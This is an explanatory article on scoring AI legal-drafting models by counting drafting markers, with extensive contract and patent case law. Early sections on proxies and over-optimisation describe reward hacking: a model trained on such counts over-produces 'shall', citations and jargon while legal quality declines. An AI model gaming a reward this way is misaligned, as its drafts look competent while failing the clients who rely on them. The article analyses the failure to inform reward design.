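# Counting Legal Drafting Conventions as a Reward for AI Models

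## Reward functions, drafting markers and legal effect

Lawyers rely on conventional wording. They write "shall" in a contract to impose a duty, and "wherein" in a patent claim (the sentence defining what a patent protects) to add a condition. In a filing to a regulator, they cite the section of the law they mean to satisfy. A computer can count such wording in a fraction of a second, which makes the count an attractive way to score an AI model's drafts during training. But a high-scoring draft may not give the client the rights or protection they need, because the same words have different effects in different documents, under different laws and on different facts.

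A *drafting marker* is a word, phrase or layout feature that convention links to a legal function. Examples include "shall", "wherein", numbered definitions and citations of statutes. *Legal effect* means the rights, duties, scope or protection that a competent decision-maker would give a document under the governing law and the facts. *Context* means everything besides the marker that legal effect depends on, namely the rest of the document, its history, the governing law and the facts.

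### The documents, and who decides what they do

A contract is an agreement that the law will enforce. Most contracts end without a lawsuit, and the parties work out between themselves what the words require. When they cannot agree, a court or an arbitrator (a private judge the parties have accepted in advance) decides.

Patent claims are the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define the protected invention. A patent office examiner decides whether to allow each one. A court later decides whether a rival's product falls within the claim's scope, the range of products or processes the claim covers. Courts, and in many countries the patent office itself, can also strike down a claim.

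A compliance filing is a document that a company sends to a regulator, or keeps ready for inspection, to show that it meets a legal requirement. A listed company's annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission is one example. The regulator judges the filing first, and a court can usually review what the regulator did. The result depends heavily on facts outside the document. A filing that describes a safety test in perfect form will not help the company if nobody ran the test.

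### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picking one according to those probabilities, and repeating. The same prompt can therefore produce many different texts, and reinforcement learning uses that variety. The training program takes a prompt, such as a request for a clause on late delivery, and samples several texts from the model. It scores each text, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring texts less likely, then samples again from the altered model. No one needs to show the model a correct clause, so training depends entirely on the score. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training legal AI, identifies scoring as the main difficulty of the method.

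Two algorithms are commonly used to make the adjustment. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second network, the value function, to predict the model's score. It then makes texts that score above the prediction more likely and those that score below it less likely. PPO also limits how much any one update gains from shifting those probabilities, so one odd batch of scores does little damage.

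Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value function. It samples a group of texts for one prompt and compares each with the rest of its group. In the notation that Sahoo and Shenk (2026) use in *Better Call Reward*, the "advantage" of text *i* is

A_i = (r(y_i) − r̄) / σ,

where r(y_i) is the text's score, r̄ the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation.

Suppose the score is the number of times "shall" appears, and four draft clauses score 2, 2, 6 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the drafts instead score 2, 2, 3 and 3, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. A draft with one extra "shall" therefore gets the same advantage as a draft with four extra, regardless of its legal quality. Training runs commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original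 model, which slows this process but does not change which texts the score favours.

Here, a *reward function* is a fixed rule that gives each output a number, and a *reward model* is a trained model that supplies the number instead. To build a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of texts in which one is marked as better, and train the model to give the better text the higher number. The pairs need not come from lawyers. For *LexReward*, a project on rewards for Chinese legal text, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) ranked their pairs using a rubric, a list of written criteria against which rules or a language model scored each text. A reward model is therefore not automatically closer to the law than a fixed rule is, because if a word count ranked the pairs, the model will tend to prefer the same words.

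### Scoring the text, or the text in its situation

Here *x* is the situation the prompt describes and *y* is the text the model produces. A reward r(y) depends only on the text, while a reward r(x,y) also depends on the situation.

Cai and colleagues use both r(y) and r(x,y). They compute r(y), which scores style, by rule and without using the question. One component, for instance, measures how far the frequency of conjunctions in an answer departs from that in real Chinese judicial documents. They use r(x,y) to check whether an answer deals with the right people, facts, statutes and conclusion. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output, assigns this score after reading the question and the answer.

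A *marker-counting reward* is a reward function computed from how many drafting markers a text contains. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum,

r(y) = w₁n₁(y) + w₂n₂(y) + …,

where each n is the count of one marker and each w is the weight the developer gives it. Sahoo and Shenk trained a model on a reward of this family, built from citations, legal jargon and length. Nothing in such a formula refers to x.

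Because of that omission, the reward cannot fully track legal effect. For example, an employment contract might bar the employee from joining a competitor for a year but have no clause choosing the governing law. If the employee lives and works in California, a statute makes that promise void in nearly all cases, while Florida courts enforce many promises of this kind. Any r(y) gives the contract the same score in both states, even though its legal effect differs. Better weights or a longer list of markers would not help, since the missing information is not in the text.

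Counting also discards most of the information that the text does contain. "The supplier shall deliver the goods by 1 May" and "The supplier shall have no duty to deliver the goods" each contain one "shall". An r(y) that parsed the grammar could tell these two sentences apart, but it would still fail on the California contract.

Scoring the text y together with its context x, as r(x,y), makes a correct score possible but doesn't guarantee it. In practice, x is whatever someone put in the prompt, which may leave out the governing law, the parties' negotiation emails, or the event three years later that starts the dispute. Even with the whole file, a model judge may reward polish. A text-only reward, r(y), works better where the situation hardly varies. If a bank issues one kind of loan to one kind of borrower under English law, x is nearly constant, and checking the text for a required clause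 could work quite well.

### Why counting appeals, and where it leads

Reinforcement learning needs scores faster than lawyers could practically supply them. Sahoo and Shenk describe a small run, about four hours on a single graphics processor, that still required scores for 15,232 texts (476 updates with 32 texts each). A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each text would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Waiting for court rulings would take even longer, and courts never rule on most contracts.

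A count costs almost nothing by comparison and needs no lawyer once someone has drawn up the list of markers. It also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas two lawyers may well disagree about a clause, and a model judge may score it differently from one reading to the next. *Closing the Loop* calls scores from human raters or a second model "noisy, costly, and gameable", and proposes translating law into a form that a computer can check. Counting deals with the noise and the cost far more simply, but it doesn't prevent gaming and probably makes it easier. Sahoo and Shenk point out that citations, Latin terms and formal phrasing are easy for software to count and just as easy for a model to over-produce.

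The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a developer rewards in place of what they actually want. For example, a call-centre manager who wants customers' problems solved may pay staff for each call they close, because closed calls are easy to count. At first staff cut the small talk, and they close more calls and solve more problems. Later they find that hanging up on a difficult caller also closes a call, so the number of closed calls keeps rising while the number of solved problems falls. The equivalent in machine learning is *over-optimisation*, training that keeps raising the proxy after the desired result has stopped improving or begun to get worse. Sahoo and Shenk cite experiments from 2022 in which Gao and colleagues trained models with PPO against a reward model and found that true quality rose and then declined while the proxy score kept rising.

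A proxy can look sound when a developer first checks it. In contracts written by lawyers, drafting markers may well correlate with competent work, since a lawyer who types "shall" usually has a duty in mind. But that correlation depends on how the texts were produced. Once training rewards the word itself, the model produces more and more texts that use "shall" to raise the score, and the original correlation is little evidence of their quality. The score keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the change. Only a separate measurement of legal effect can show when it peaked, and counting was meant to avoid the expense of that measurement.

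### Legal models on the market

Companies already sell frontier models for legal work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026), Claude for Legal, launched in May 2026, can compare contracts with a company's standard terms and flag each clause that differs. A lawyer then judges the results. OpenAI supplies GPT-6 Astra to Harvey, a legal software company whose customers use it to draft complex legal documents. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports better formatting and context awareness but gives no figures.

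As of early December 2026, no company that sells AI for legal drafting appears to have published the rewards it uses to train for that task. Some may have no separate legal reward to publish. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, describes OpenAI's legal product as GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and a set of instructions added. Any reward that shaped its drafting would then most likely date from the general training of GPT-6 Astra. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw research database, did train its own legal model. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, spoke to Bronsdon (2026), in *Thomson 1*, about selecting the company's legal, tax and news material for continued pretraining. This stage trains a model to predict the next word of existing texts, which does not require a reward for good drafting.

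Companies do publish test results. Riley reports that Astra for Law passed the correctness check on 54% of 200 legal research questions, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with web search alone. Those figures concern finding legal authorities, so they don't show how OpenAI scored drafts in training, or whether it scored legal drafts at all.

The legal reward functions open to inspection come from researchers. Cai and colleagues released their data and code, but their rewards cover Chinese legal questions and judicial style, not contracts or patent claims. Sahoo and Shenk released the code for a reward they built so they could observe it failing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the style of any legal product on sale results from training with a reward that counts drafting markers.

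## Contract wording and what it does

In a contract, "shall" can do at least four different jobs, and a count treats them all alike.

| Wording | Job of "shall" | Practical result |
|---|---|---|
| "The seller shall deliver the goods by 1 May." | Imposes a duty | A late seller owes compensation |
| "Delivery by 1 May shall be a condition of payment." | Sets a condition | If delivery is late, the buyer need not pay |
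| "This agreement shall end on 1 May." | States a future fact | The agreement ends without anyone doing anything |
| "The buyer shall be free to inspect the goods." | Gives permission | The buyer can inspect or not, as it likes |

The difference between a duty and a condition decided *Howard v. Federal Crop Insurance Corp.* (1976). Farmers in North Carolina claimed on their insurance for rain-damaged tobacco, but ploughed the stalks under before the insurer's inspector came. The policy said the stalks "shall not be destroyed" until the insurer had inspected them. The insurer called this a condition, which would have meant the farmers lost their whole claim. A federal appeals court read it as a promise, so ploughing too early did not by itself forfeit the payout. The judges gave two reasons, neither of which came from the sentence containing "shall". Another paragraph of the policy used the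 words "condition precedent", so the drafter knew how to write a condition, and courts generally read doubtful wording so as to avoid a forfeiture.

In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), a case about a statute, the US Supreme Court acknowledged that legal writers sometimes use "shall" to mean "should", "will" or even "may".

### Who owns the invention

Under US patent law, an invention belongs first to the person who made it. An employer that wants the patent needs an assignment, a written transfer of ownership. Staff usually sign their contracts before they have invented anything, so the clause must cover future inventions. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears most US patent appeals, treats "I hereby assign" as a transfer that takes effect automatically once the invention exists. It treats "I agree to assign" as a promise, so the employer needs another signed document later.

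Stanford University lost a patent case over this distinction. The facts appear in the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011). Mark Holodniy, a research fellow, signed a Stanford form in which he agreed "to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then arranged for him to learn a DNA-copying technique at Cetus, a small company. To get in, Holodniy signed a visitor's form with the words "will assign and do hereby assign". Over the next nine months he worked out a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Back at Stanford, he signed a further assignment to the university, which obtained three patents.

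Roche later bought the relevant part of Cetus and sold HIV test kits, and Stanford sued it for infringement. The Federal Circuit held that Holodniy had already transferred his rights to Cetus by signing its form, so he had none left to give Stanford. Roche was therefore a co-owner, and Stanford could not sue it. The Supreme Court upheld the result. It considered whether a statute on federally funded research gave Stanford ownership regardless of the forms, but declined to review how the Federal Circuit had read them.

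Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought this reading made "too much of too little". He wrote that under an older rule, both forms would have created only a claim to the invention, and Stanford's came first. By his account, the Federal Circuit replaced that rule in 1991 without explaining why. If Breyer was right about the history, the effect of Holodniy's Stanford form changed about three years after he signed it, although its wording stayed the same. Breyer called the newer rule a "technical drafting trap for the unwary", but conceded that experts could avoid it by copying the words the court had approved.

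The Federal Circuit considered a third common wording, "shall be the property of", in *Omni MedSci, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2021). Mohammed Islam, a professor at the University of Michigan, had agreed to follow its bylaws, under which patents from university-supported work "shall be the property of the University". Islam took unpaid leave to start a laser company, applied for patents and transferred them to Omni MedSci, which sued Apple. Apple argued that Omni had no right to sue because the university owned the patents.

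Two of the three judges ruled for Omni. The bylaw had no present-tense verb of transfer, unlike every clause in which the court had previously found an automatic transfer. Another paragraph of the bylaw provided that patents made without university support "shall be the property of the inventor", and an inventor cannot transfer a patent to himself. Since the phrase transferred nothing there, the judges gave it the same meaning in the paragraph about the university. Michigan's own form for reporting inventions also contained the words "hereby assign", which suggested that the bylaw had not already transferred ownership.

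Apple pointed to federal statutes with very similar wording. Inventions made under certain NASA contracts, for example, "shall be the exclusive property of the United States", which does give the government ownership. The majority answered that Congress was deciding who owns an invention from the start, whereas the bylaw concerned a transfer between private parties. Judge Pauline Newman dissented. She thought the future tense was the natural way to write about future inventions, and noted that the university had relied on this reading for decades. She also cited a Maryland federal court that had read "shall become the absolute property of" as an automatic transfer.

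The majority said it was not looking for "magic words", and added in a footnote that present-tense wording would not necessarily decide every case. "Hereby assigns" is still much the safer wording for an American employment contract.

### One clause, two owners

Suppose a model drafts an agreement between an engineer and her employer, Acme, and produces two versions of the ownership clause.

Version A reads, "The Engineer hereby assigns to Acme all right, title and interest in each Report and agrees to assign to Acme all right, title and interest in each Invention."

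Version B reads, "The Engineer hereby assigns to Acme all right, title and interest in each Invention and agrees to assign to Acme all right, title and interest in each Report."

The two versions contain the same words, with "Report" and "Invention" swapped. Each has one "hereby", one "agrees", two forms of "assign" and two uses of "right, title and interest". At one point per occurrence, both versions score 6, and they would tie under any other weights.

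After signing, the engineer spends a month at another company, Birch, where she also signs a visitor form that reads "I hereby assign to Birch all inventions I make here". She invents a valve there and applies for a patent. Under version A, Acme has only a promise, so ownership passes to Birch. Acme can sue the engineer for breaking her promise, and might get the patent from Birch if Birch knew about it. Under version B, Acme owns the valve as soon as it exists, so the engineer has nothing to transfer to Birch.

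A more precise fixed rule could check whether "hereby assigns" applies to "Invention" and rank version B higher. That would be an improvement for a model that drafts only for American employers. But if the engineer signs a proper assignment after inventing the valve and never visits Birch, Acme owns the valve under either version. Version B can also fail, because a federal statute protects a later buyer who pays for patent rights without knowing of an earlier transfer that nobody recorded in time. If the model is drafting for the engineer, version A may be the better clause.

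### Efforts and labels

The legal effect of a promise to use "best efforts" depends on the jurisdiction as well as the facts. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a brewer had broken its promise to use best efforts to sell Ballantine beer. The brewer did not have to bankrupt itself, but it could not put its own profit ahead of everything else. An Illinois appeals court had held in *Kraftco v. Kolbus* (1971) that a bare promise of best efforts was too vague to enforce.

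Courts also differ on whether "best" demands more than "reasonable". In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the English High Court said that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to try one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" requires it to try them all. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court read both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" in a merger agreement as requiring all reasonable steps. A model trained to prefer "best efforts" as the stronger phrase might therefore help its client under English law but not under Delaware law.

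Courts give some contract labels hardly any weight. In March 1983 Wendy Mountford signed a "licence agreement" for two rooms at £37 a week, which could be ended on 14 days' notice. A licence only gives permission to occupy a property, whereas a tenancy gives the occupier a right in the property itself, and at that time often brought rent control too. Mountford also signed a declaration in the document that it created no tenancy. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *Street v Mountford* (1985) that she was a tenant anyway.

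She was a tenant because she had exclusive possession of the rooms, for a fixed or recurring period, at a rent. In a passage that Legal Action Group reproduces, Lord Templeman compared the landlord to a manufacturer who makes a five-pronged digging fork and insists that it is a spade. But someone with exclusive possession may not be a tenant if facts outside the document explain the arrangement, such as an employee who lives in a property because of the job or a buyer who moves in before the sale is complete.

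A 1989 Court of Appeal judgment, published by the case-law database BAILII, said that the labels on agreements for accommodation "give no guidance at all", because homeless people are under enormous pressure to sign whatever gets them a room. Landlords had also tried stronger wording, including a clause that expressly denied the occupiers exclusive possession, but the House of Lords disregarded that too. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that courts are becoming less vigilant about such "sham devices", though the distinction between tenant and licensee still matters.

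### Wording that settles the effect

Counting markers comes close to measuring legal effect for some contract wording. The clearest example is Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on which almost every US state bases its rules for selling goods. When a merchant sells goods, the law adds an unwritten promise, called the implied warranty of merchantability, that they are fit for ordinary use. A seller can exclude this warranty with a clause that mentions "merchantability". If the contract is in writing, the clause must also be conspicuous, for example in capitals or bold type. A simple program can check both requirements. Phrases such as "as is" usually exclude the implied warranties too, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise.

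A federal statute stops sellers who give a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming the implied warranties altogether, and some states protect consumers further. Between two businesses, though, the required wording in the required type will usually exclude those warranties. One mention is enough, so a reward for this clause should check whether the word is present. Rewarding each repetition would teach the model to add sentences with no legal effect.

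Clear express conditions can be just as strict. In *Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995), two firms agreed that there would be no sublease "unless and until" one of them delivered the landlord's written consent to building work by a set date. That firm's lawyer telephoned on the last day to say the landlord had consented, but the written consent arrived weeks later. A jury decided this was close enough and awarded $1.2 million. New York's highest court overturned the award because a party must meet an express condition exactly. However, the other side can waive a condition by its conduct, and courts sometimes excuse one to prevent a disproportionate loss.

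The law uses "merchantability" differently from "licence" or "best efforts". The commercial code attaches a consequence to the word "merchantability" itself, whereas a judge treats "licence" as, at most, evidence of what the parties arranged, which other evidence can outweigh. To find out which kind of wording a clause contains, a developer can keep the words fixed and vary everything else that might plausibly change, including the other clauses, the governing law and the parties' conduct. If the legal effect stays the same throughout, the words largely determine it, and a reward can safely be based on their presence.

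Whether a wording passes this test depends on which contracts the model will draft. A conspicuous mention of merchantability passes for machinery sold between American companies, but fails if the buyers include consumers. "Hereby assigns" passes for most American employment contracts, with the exceptions already described. "Licence" fails if the occupier has sole use of the rooms and pays rent for a term.

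### Copied wording that nobody understands

Lawyers seldom write a contract from scratch, since adapting an old one is quicker and usually safer. A developer choosing drafting conventions to reward would naturally take common phrases from those older contracts. One such phrase, *pari passu* (Latin for "on equal footing"), appears in nearly all government bonds, and its history is a reason for some caution about this approach.

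In bonds issued from 1994 onwards, Argentina promised that its payment obligations "shall at all times rank at least equally" with its other foreign debt. It defaulted in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered creditors new bonds worth a fraction of the old ones, and holders of more than 91% of the defaulted foreign debt eventually accepted. Argentina paid them but not the rest, the "holdouts", some of whom sued. Argentina argued that the clause only stopped it from giving other debts a higher legal rank, and claimed that this was the settled reading. The holdouts said that they were entitled to payment whenever the new bondholders were paid. In 2012 the Second Circuit, in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina*, quoted a footnote in Argentina's own brief saying that "no one knows what the clause really means", and upheld an order that barred Argentina from paying the new bondholders unless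 it also paid the holdouts.

Four years later, different holdouts relied on the same clause before Thomas Griesa, the trial judge who had made the original order, and lost. Clifford Chance's *Sovereign pari passu clauses* (2017) explains that Griesa held that paying other creditors first did not breach the clause on its own. The earlier breach had also depended on Argentina's conduct, including a "lock law" that prohibited settlement with the holdouts. A new government had since repealed that law and begun to settle. The ruling also matters for Venezuela, because much of its debt contains nearly identical language, according to Credit Slips' *The Pari Passu Strategy in Venezuela* (2018). Bonds under English law may work differently.

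The clause exists in several versions, and the 2012 ruling gave weight to the exact wording. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, used the market's response to the ruling to test whether the differences were deliberate or accidents of copying. They collected 691 bond offerings made under foreign law by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016, and sorted them by clause version. If the differences were deliberate, governments whose clause the court had reinterpreted should have written new language to restore their original bargain, while the others kept their wording. If the differences were accidental, all the governments should have gradually returned to one version.

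| Version of the clause | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds "rank equally" with other debt | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally "in right of payment" | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Either of these, subject to the country's own mandatory law | 47.2% | 21.5% |

A fourth version, which promised equal payment outright, accounted for about 1% of offerings over the whole period. The return to the oldest wording, "rank equally", fits the copying explanation. In interviews with the researchers, market participants commonly said the variations were meaningless.

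Another possible explanation is that governments gave up a distinction they once cared about because investors prefer standard bonds. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a trade association had both recommended changing the clause, and lawyers and officials discussed the reform at three meetings in October 2014, just before the wording began to change quickly. Choi and colleagues tried to rule out IMF pressure by pointing to 12 cases in which governments removed the "mandatory law" exception. That made the governments more vulnerable to holdouts, which is presumably the opposite of what the IMF would want. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the removals would also make sense if the IMF just wanted everyone to use the same clause. Their evidence is good for this one clause but weaker for boilerplate in general.

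*The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017), by the same researchers, describes how a clause can lose its meaning. Lawyers repeat it by rote until nobody remembers its purpose, and small additions then pile up because nobody can tell whether they matter. Correcting such a clause is also slow. Meaningful revisions did not appear until late 2014, about three years after the trial court's first ruling, and in the meantime governments sold trillions of dollars of bonds with the old wording.

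Copied wording can also be harmful by design. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) examined a random sample of government bonds and found 17 kinds of wording that created a serious risk for one side. Some were plain mistakes, but many looked like deliberate changes by lawyers for the borrowing governments. Because later drafters copy the altered text, a clause that quietly favours borrowers can become standard. A reward for using common phrases would then teach a model to include that clause, even when it is drafting for the lender.

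The economists Clifford Smith and Jerold Warner argued in 1979 that competition weeds out harmful contract terms, so the standard terms that survive are probably good solutions. Standard wording also lowers drafting costs and lets investors trade bonds without studying each contract. Scott and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that few problems arise when lawyers reuse wording for the same type of contract.

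The argument is most convincing where the people who choose the wording also bear the losses when it fails. Bond lawyers and bankers earn their fees when the bonds sell, and a default may be decades away. In *Revising Boilerplate*, Choi, Scott and Gulati (2019) compared deals by private and public companies and found preliminary evidence that private companies updated a standard clause more. They think lawyers' and clients' interests are probably more closely aligned in private companies' deals. A developer choosing phrases to reward has more reason to trust wording from a market where those interests are aligned, especially if courts have tested it, than wording that is merely common.

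## Patent claim wording and the scope it gives

Patent claims seem better suited to marker counting than contracts are, because drafters share a small stock of phrases, American courts have ruled on most of them, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tells its examiners in a published manual what effect to give them. A few of these phrases have nearly fixed meanings, but "wherein", which is probably the most recognisable, does not.

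### How a claim sets its boundary

A patent's claims follow its specification, which describes the invention, usually with drawings and examples. Each requirement in a claim is called a *limitation*. A product infringes only if it meets every limitation or has an equivalent for each one it does not meet. The law firm Venable describes an equivalent as a feature that does much the same job in much the same way, with much the same result.

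A claim to "a chair comprising a seat and four legs" covers a four-legged chair with or without arms. If the drafter adds "and a headrest", rivals can sell chairs without headrests without infringing the claim. Added limitations normally narrow a claim because each one gives competitors another feature they can leave out to avoid it. Listing alternatives broadens a claim, so "legs of oak, ash or beech" covers more chairs than "legs of oak", although it is longer.

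Applicants usually start with the broadest claim they think they can get. The examiner searches the prior art (earlier patents, publications and products) and rejects a claim that covers something already known or obvious. The applicant then typically adds a limitation, often taken from a dependent claim, which refers back to an earlier claim and adds a requirement, such as "The chair of claim 1, wherein the legs fold".

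A narrower claim is easier to get and harder to invalidate, but rivals can design around it more easily. Lee (2024), in *InstructPatentGPT*, a project to train a patent-writing model, suggests that a reward could favour short claims when the applicant wants broad protection and long claims when getting the patent matters more. Long claims may produce a less valuable patent. A reward with a fixed preference for either will therefore be wrong for some clients, however well it measures scope.

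A claim's scope also depends on who is reading it. The USPTO's *Claim Interpretation; Broadest Reasonable Interpretation* (2019), a chapter of the examiners' manual, requires an examiner to read a claim as broadly as is reasonable in light of the specification. The applicant can still change the wording at that stage, so a broad reading reveals problems early. A court does not apply this standard to a granted patent, and it can draw on the full prosecution history, the record of what the applicant and the examiner told each other.

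### Open and closed claims

The phrase that introduces a claim's list of parts comes closest to having a fixed effect. "Comprising" leaves the list open, so a product with extra parts still infringes. In *Gillette v. Energizer* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that a claim to a razor unit comprising "first, second, and third blades" could cover razors with more than three blades. "Consisting of" closes the list, so adding a part usually takes a product outside the claim.

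Even the closed phrase "consisting of" has exceptions. A bone repair kit infringed a claim to a kit "consisting of" certain chemicals although it also contained a spatula, because the spatula had nothing to do with the invention. The phrase closes the whole claim when it comes directly after the opening words, but in a later clause it normally closes only the part that clause describes. For example, a claim to "a lamp comprising a bulb and a shade, the shade consisting of paper" still covers a lamp with a clock in its base.

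"Consisting essentially of" falls between the two. It allows additions that do not materially affect the invention's basic and novel characteristics, which a reader has to identify from the specification. In one steel-coating case, the court read the phrase as allowing no more than about 0.5% silicon because, according to the specification, more than that was harmful. If the patent doesn't make these characteristics clear, USPTO examiners treat the phrase as "comprising" when they compare the claim with the prior art.

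The prosecution history can change the usual meaning of a claim phrase. The patent in *Eye Therapies v. Slayback* (2025) claimed a method of reducing eye redness "consisting essentially of" giving the patient a low dose of the drug brimonidine. The phrase would usually allow a second drug that made no material difference. But the applicant had replaced "comprising" with this phrase to get past an earlier patent on brimonidine combined with another drug, and had told the examiner that its method needed no other active ingredient. The Federal Circuit therefore held that the phrase excluded other active ingredients. It sent the case back to the USPTO's appeal board, which had found the claims obvious on the broader reading.

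"Comprising" and "consisting of" rarely have unusual meanings in patent claims. Duane Morris (2025), a law firm, notes that when a claim term does have an unusual meaning, it is usually some other term. A developer could reasonably build a rule on these two phrases, provided the rule checks where the phrase stands and what the client wants. One occurrence of the phrase is enough, as with "merchantability" in a sales contract.

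### "Wherein" and "whereby"

A "wherein" clause narrows a claim if it states a real requirement, but not if it only describes a benefit the drafter hopes for. Under the USPTO's manual for examiners, whether a "wherein" or "whereby" clause narrows a claim depends on the facts of each case.

The Federal Circuit's *Allergan Sales, LLC v. Sandoz, Inc.* (2019) concerned eye drops for glaucoma. Allergan had patented a method of giving patients two drugs, brimonidine and timolol, in one solution twice a day. The claim specified the concentrations and added two "wherein" clauses. One required the method to be as effective as giving brimonidine alone three times a day. The other required it to cause fewer of certain side effects, such as itching and drowsiness, than that older treatment.

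Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that these clauses only reported what happened when patients took the drops, and so did not limit the claim. Ignoring the clauses would make the claim broader, which usually hurts an accused infringer, but Sandoz argued that it would also make the claim invalid, because courts had already held similar claims without the clauses obvious.

The court held that the clauses limited the claim, and upheld an order provisionally blocking Sandoz's product. It relied mainly on evidence outside the clauses. The specification presented better safety and effectiveness as the point of the invention and compared the drops with the older treatments. Allergan had cited both benefits in response to the examiner's rejection of its claims, and the examiner had cited them when allowing the patents.

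Chief Judge Sharon Prost agreed with the result but would have started with the claim's words, because the clauses set specific benchmarks that a doctor could measure. She also noted that the claim said "comprising", which left room for different preservatives and other ingredients, and nobody had shown that every such mixture would meet the benchmarks. Prost worried that if courts began by doubting whether words in the body of a claim meant anything, the public could no longer rely on claims to learn what a patent covers.

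*Minton v. NASD* (2003) concerned a patent on a method of trading securities over a computer network, "whereby" the security was traded "efficiently". Here, by contrast, the Federal Circuit gave "efficiently" no weight, because the word was praise for the result and did not specify how to carry out the trade. The patent was invalid because, more than a year before applying, Minton had leased to a brokerage a system that did everything else in the claim.

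A program that looked for measurable quantities might sort these two cases correctly, because "efficiently" is vague and Allergan's benchmarks are precise. It would have more trouble with *Bristol-Myers v. Ben Venue* (2001), where the disputed words described the effect of specified doses of a cancer drug. The applicant had added them voluntarily after the examiner indicated that the claims were allowable. The court held that the words did not limit the claims, partly for that reason and partly because they did not change how anyone would give the drug. In *Allergan* the court distinguished *Bristol-Myers* on the basis of the prosecution history. If Allergan had volunteered its two clauses after approval, Sandoz would have had a much better argument, though Prost would probably still have found them limiting.

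"Wherein" is also often optional. A second chapter of the manual, the USPTO's *Claims Must Particularly Point Out and Distinctly Claim the Invention* (2019), gives two ways to claim a choice of materials: "wherein the material is A, B, or C" and "a material selected from the group consisting of A, B, and C". The format does not determine how examiners treat the claim.

### "When" can remove a requirement

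Adding a condition to a method claim can make it broader. Suppose an inventor claims "a method comprising measuring a patient's heart rate and sounding an alarm". A doctor who only measures the heart rate does not perform this method. The inventor then adds "when the rate exceeds 150" to narrow the claim. If a patient's heart rate never exceeds 150, the method requires no alarm, so a doctor who only measures that patient's heart rate has arguably performed the whole method. Doctors have done that for centuries, so the new claim is probably unpatentable.

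The USPTO's appeal board adopted this approach in *Ex parte Schulhauser* (2016), which concerned the monitoring of heart signals. The application claimed a method and a system with the same conditional step. The board held that the examiner did not need to show that this step was obvious in the method claim, because someone could carry out the method without the condition arising. Whether or not the condition arose, the system claim required equipment capable of performing the step, so the examiner had to find such equipment in the prior art to reject that claim as obvious.

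The same conditional wording imposed a requirement in one claim but not in the other. A drafter can usually avoid this problem by making the condition part of the method, for example "detecting that the rate exceeds 150 and then sounding an alarm". Under the manual, if the claimed method requires the condition to occur, it also requires the step that follows. *Schulhauser* governs how examiners read pending claims, but a court might read a granted claim differently.

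### "Means for" and "said"

By statute, a claim to a box with "means for fastening the lid" covers only the fasteners described in the specification and their equivalents, although the wording appears to cover every fastener. If the specification describes only a screw, a magnetic catch may fall outside the claim. If it describes no fastener, the claim is invalid for being unclear, or *indefinite* in patent law.

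The word "means" creates a presumption that this rule applies, which the patent owner can rebut by showing that the claim itself describes enough structure to perform the claimed function. For some years, leaving the word out created a strong presumption that the rule did not apply. The Federal Circuit stopped treating that presumption as strong in *Williamson v. Citrix* (2015). The patent, on a virtual classroom, claimed a "distributed learning control module" that received and relayed communications between computers. The court held that "module" was a substitute for "means" because a skilled reader could not tell from the word what structure it referred to. The specification did not describe an algorithm for the module's functions, so the claims that used the phrase were invalid.

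A reward that penalised the word "means" would achieve little, because a model could switch to "module" or "mechanism" without fixing the underlying problem. To score the clause properly, the reward would have to depend on whether the term names a known structure and, if it does not, whether the specification describes one.

Under the rule of *antecedent basis*, "the lever" or "said lever" must refer to a lever that the claim has already introduced. The USPTO manual gives several ways to break this rule, each of which can make a claim indefinite: mentioning "the lever" without having introduced one, introducing two levers and then referring to "said lever", or introducing "a lever" and later calling it "said aluminum lever".

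A missing introduction does not always invalidate a claim. A claim can refer to "the outer surface of said sphere" without first stating that the sphere has an outer surface, since every sphere has one. "A controlled stream of fluid" was also enough to introduce "the controlled fluid". The legal test is whether a skilled reader could reasonably work out what the claim covers.

"Said" can also narrow a claim. In *Salazar v. AT&T* (2023), the claim introduced "a microprocessor" and then listed several tasks for "said microprocessor". The Federal Circuit held that a product could contain more than one microprocessor, but at least one had to be capable of all the tasks. The court compared this to a requirement for a dog that rolls over and fetches sticks, which an owner can't meet with two dogs that each do only one of those things.

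### Claim length as a measure of scope

To measure patent scope across millions of documents, some economists count the words in claims, reasoning that a longer claim usually contains more limitations. Marco, Sarnoff and deGrazia (2016), in *Patent Claims and Patent Scope*, tested this on US applications published between 2001 and 2014. They counted the words in each application's shortest independent claim (one that does not refer back to another claim). For 2.1 million applications that became patents, they compared the published wording with the granted wording.

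| Shortest independent claim | Mean length | Middle half of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Published applications later abandoned | 94 words | 46 to 115 words |
| Published applications later granted | 111 words | 58 to 137 words |
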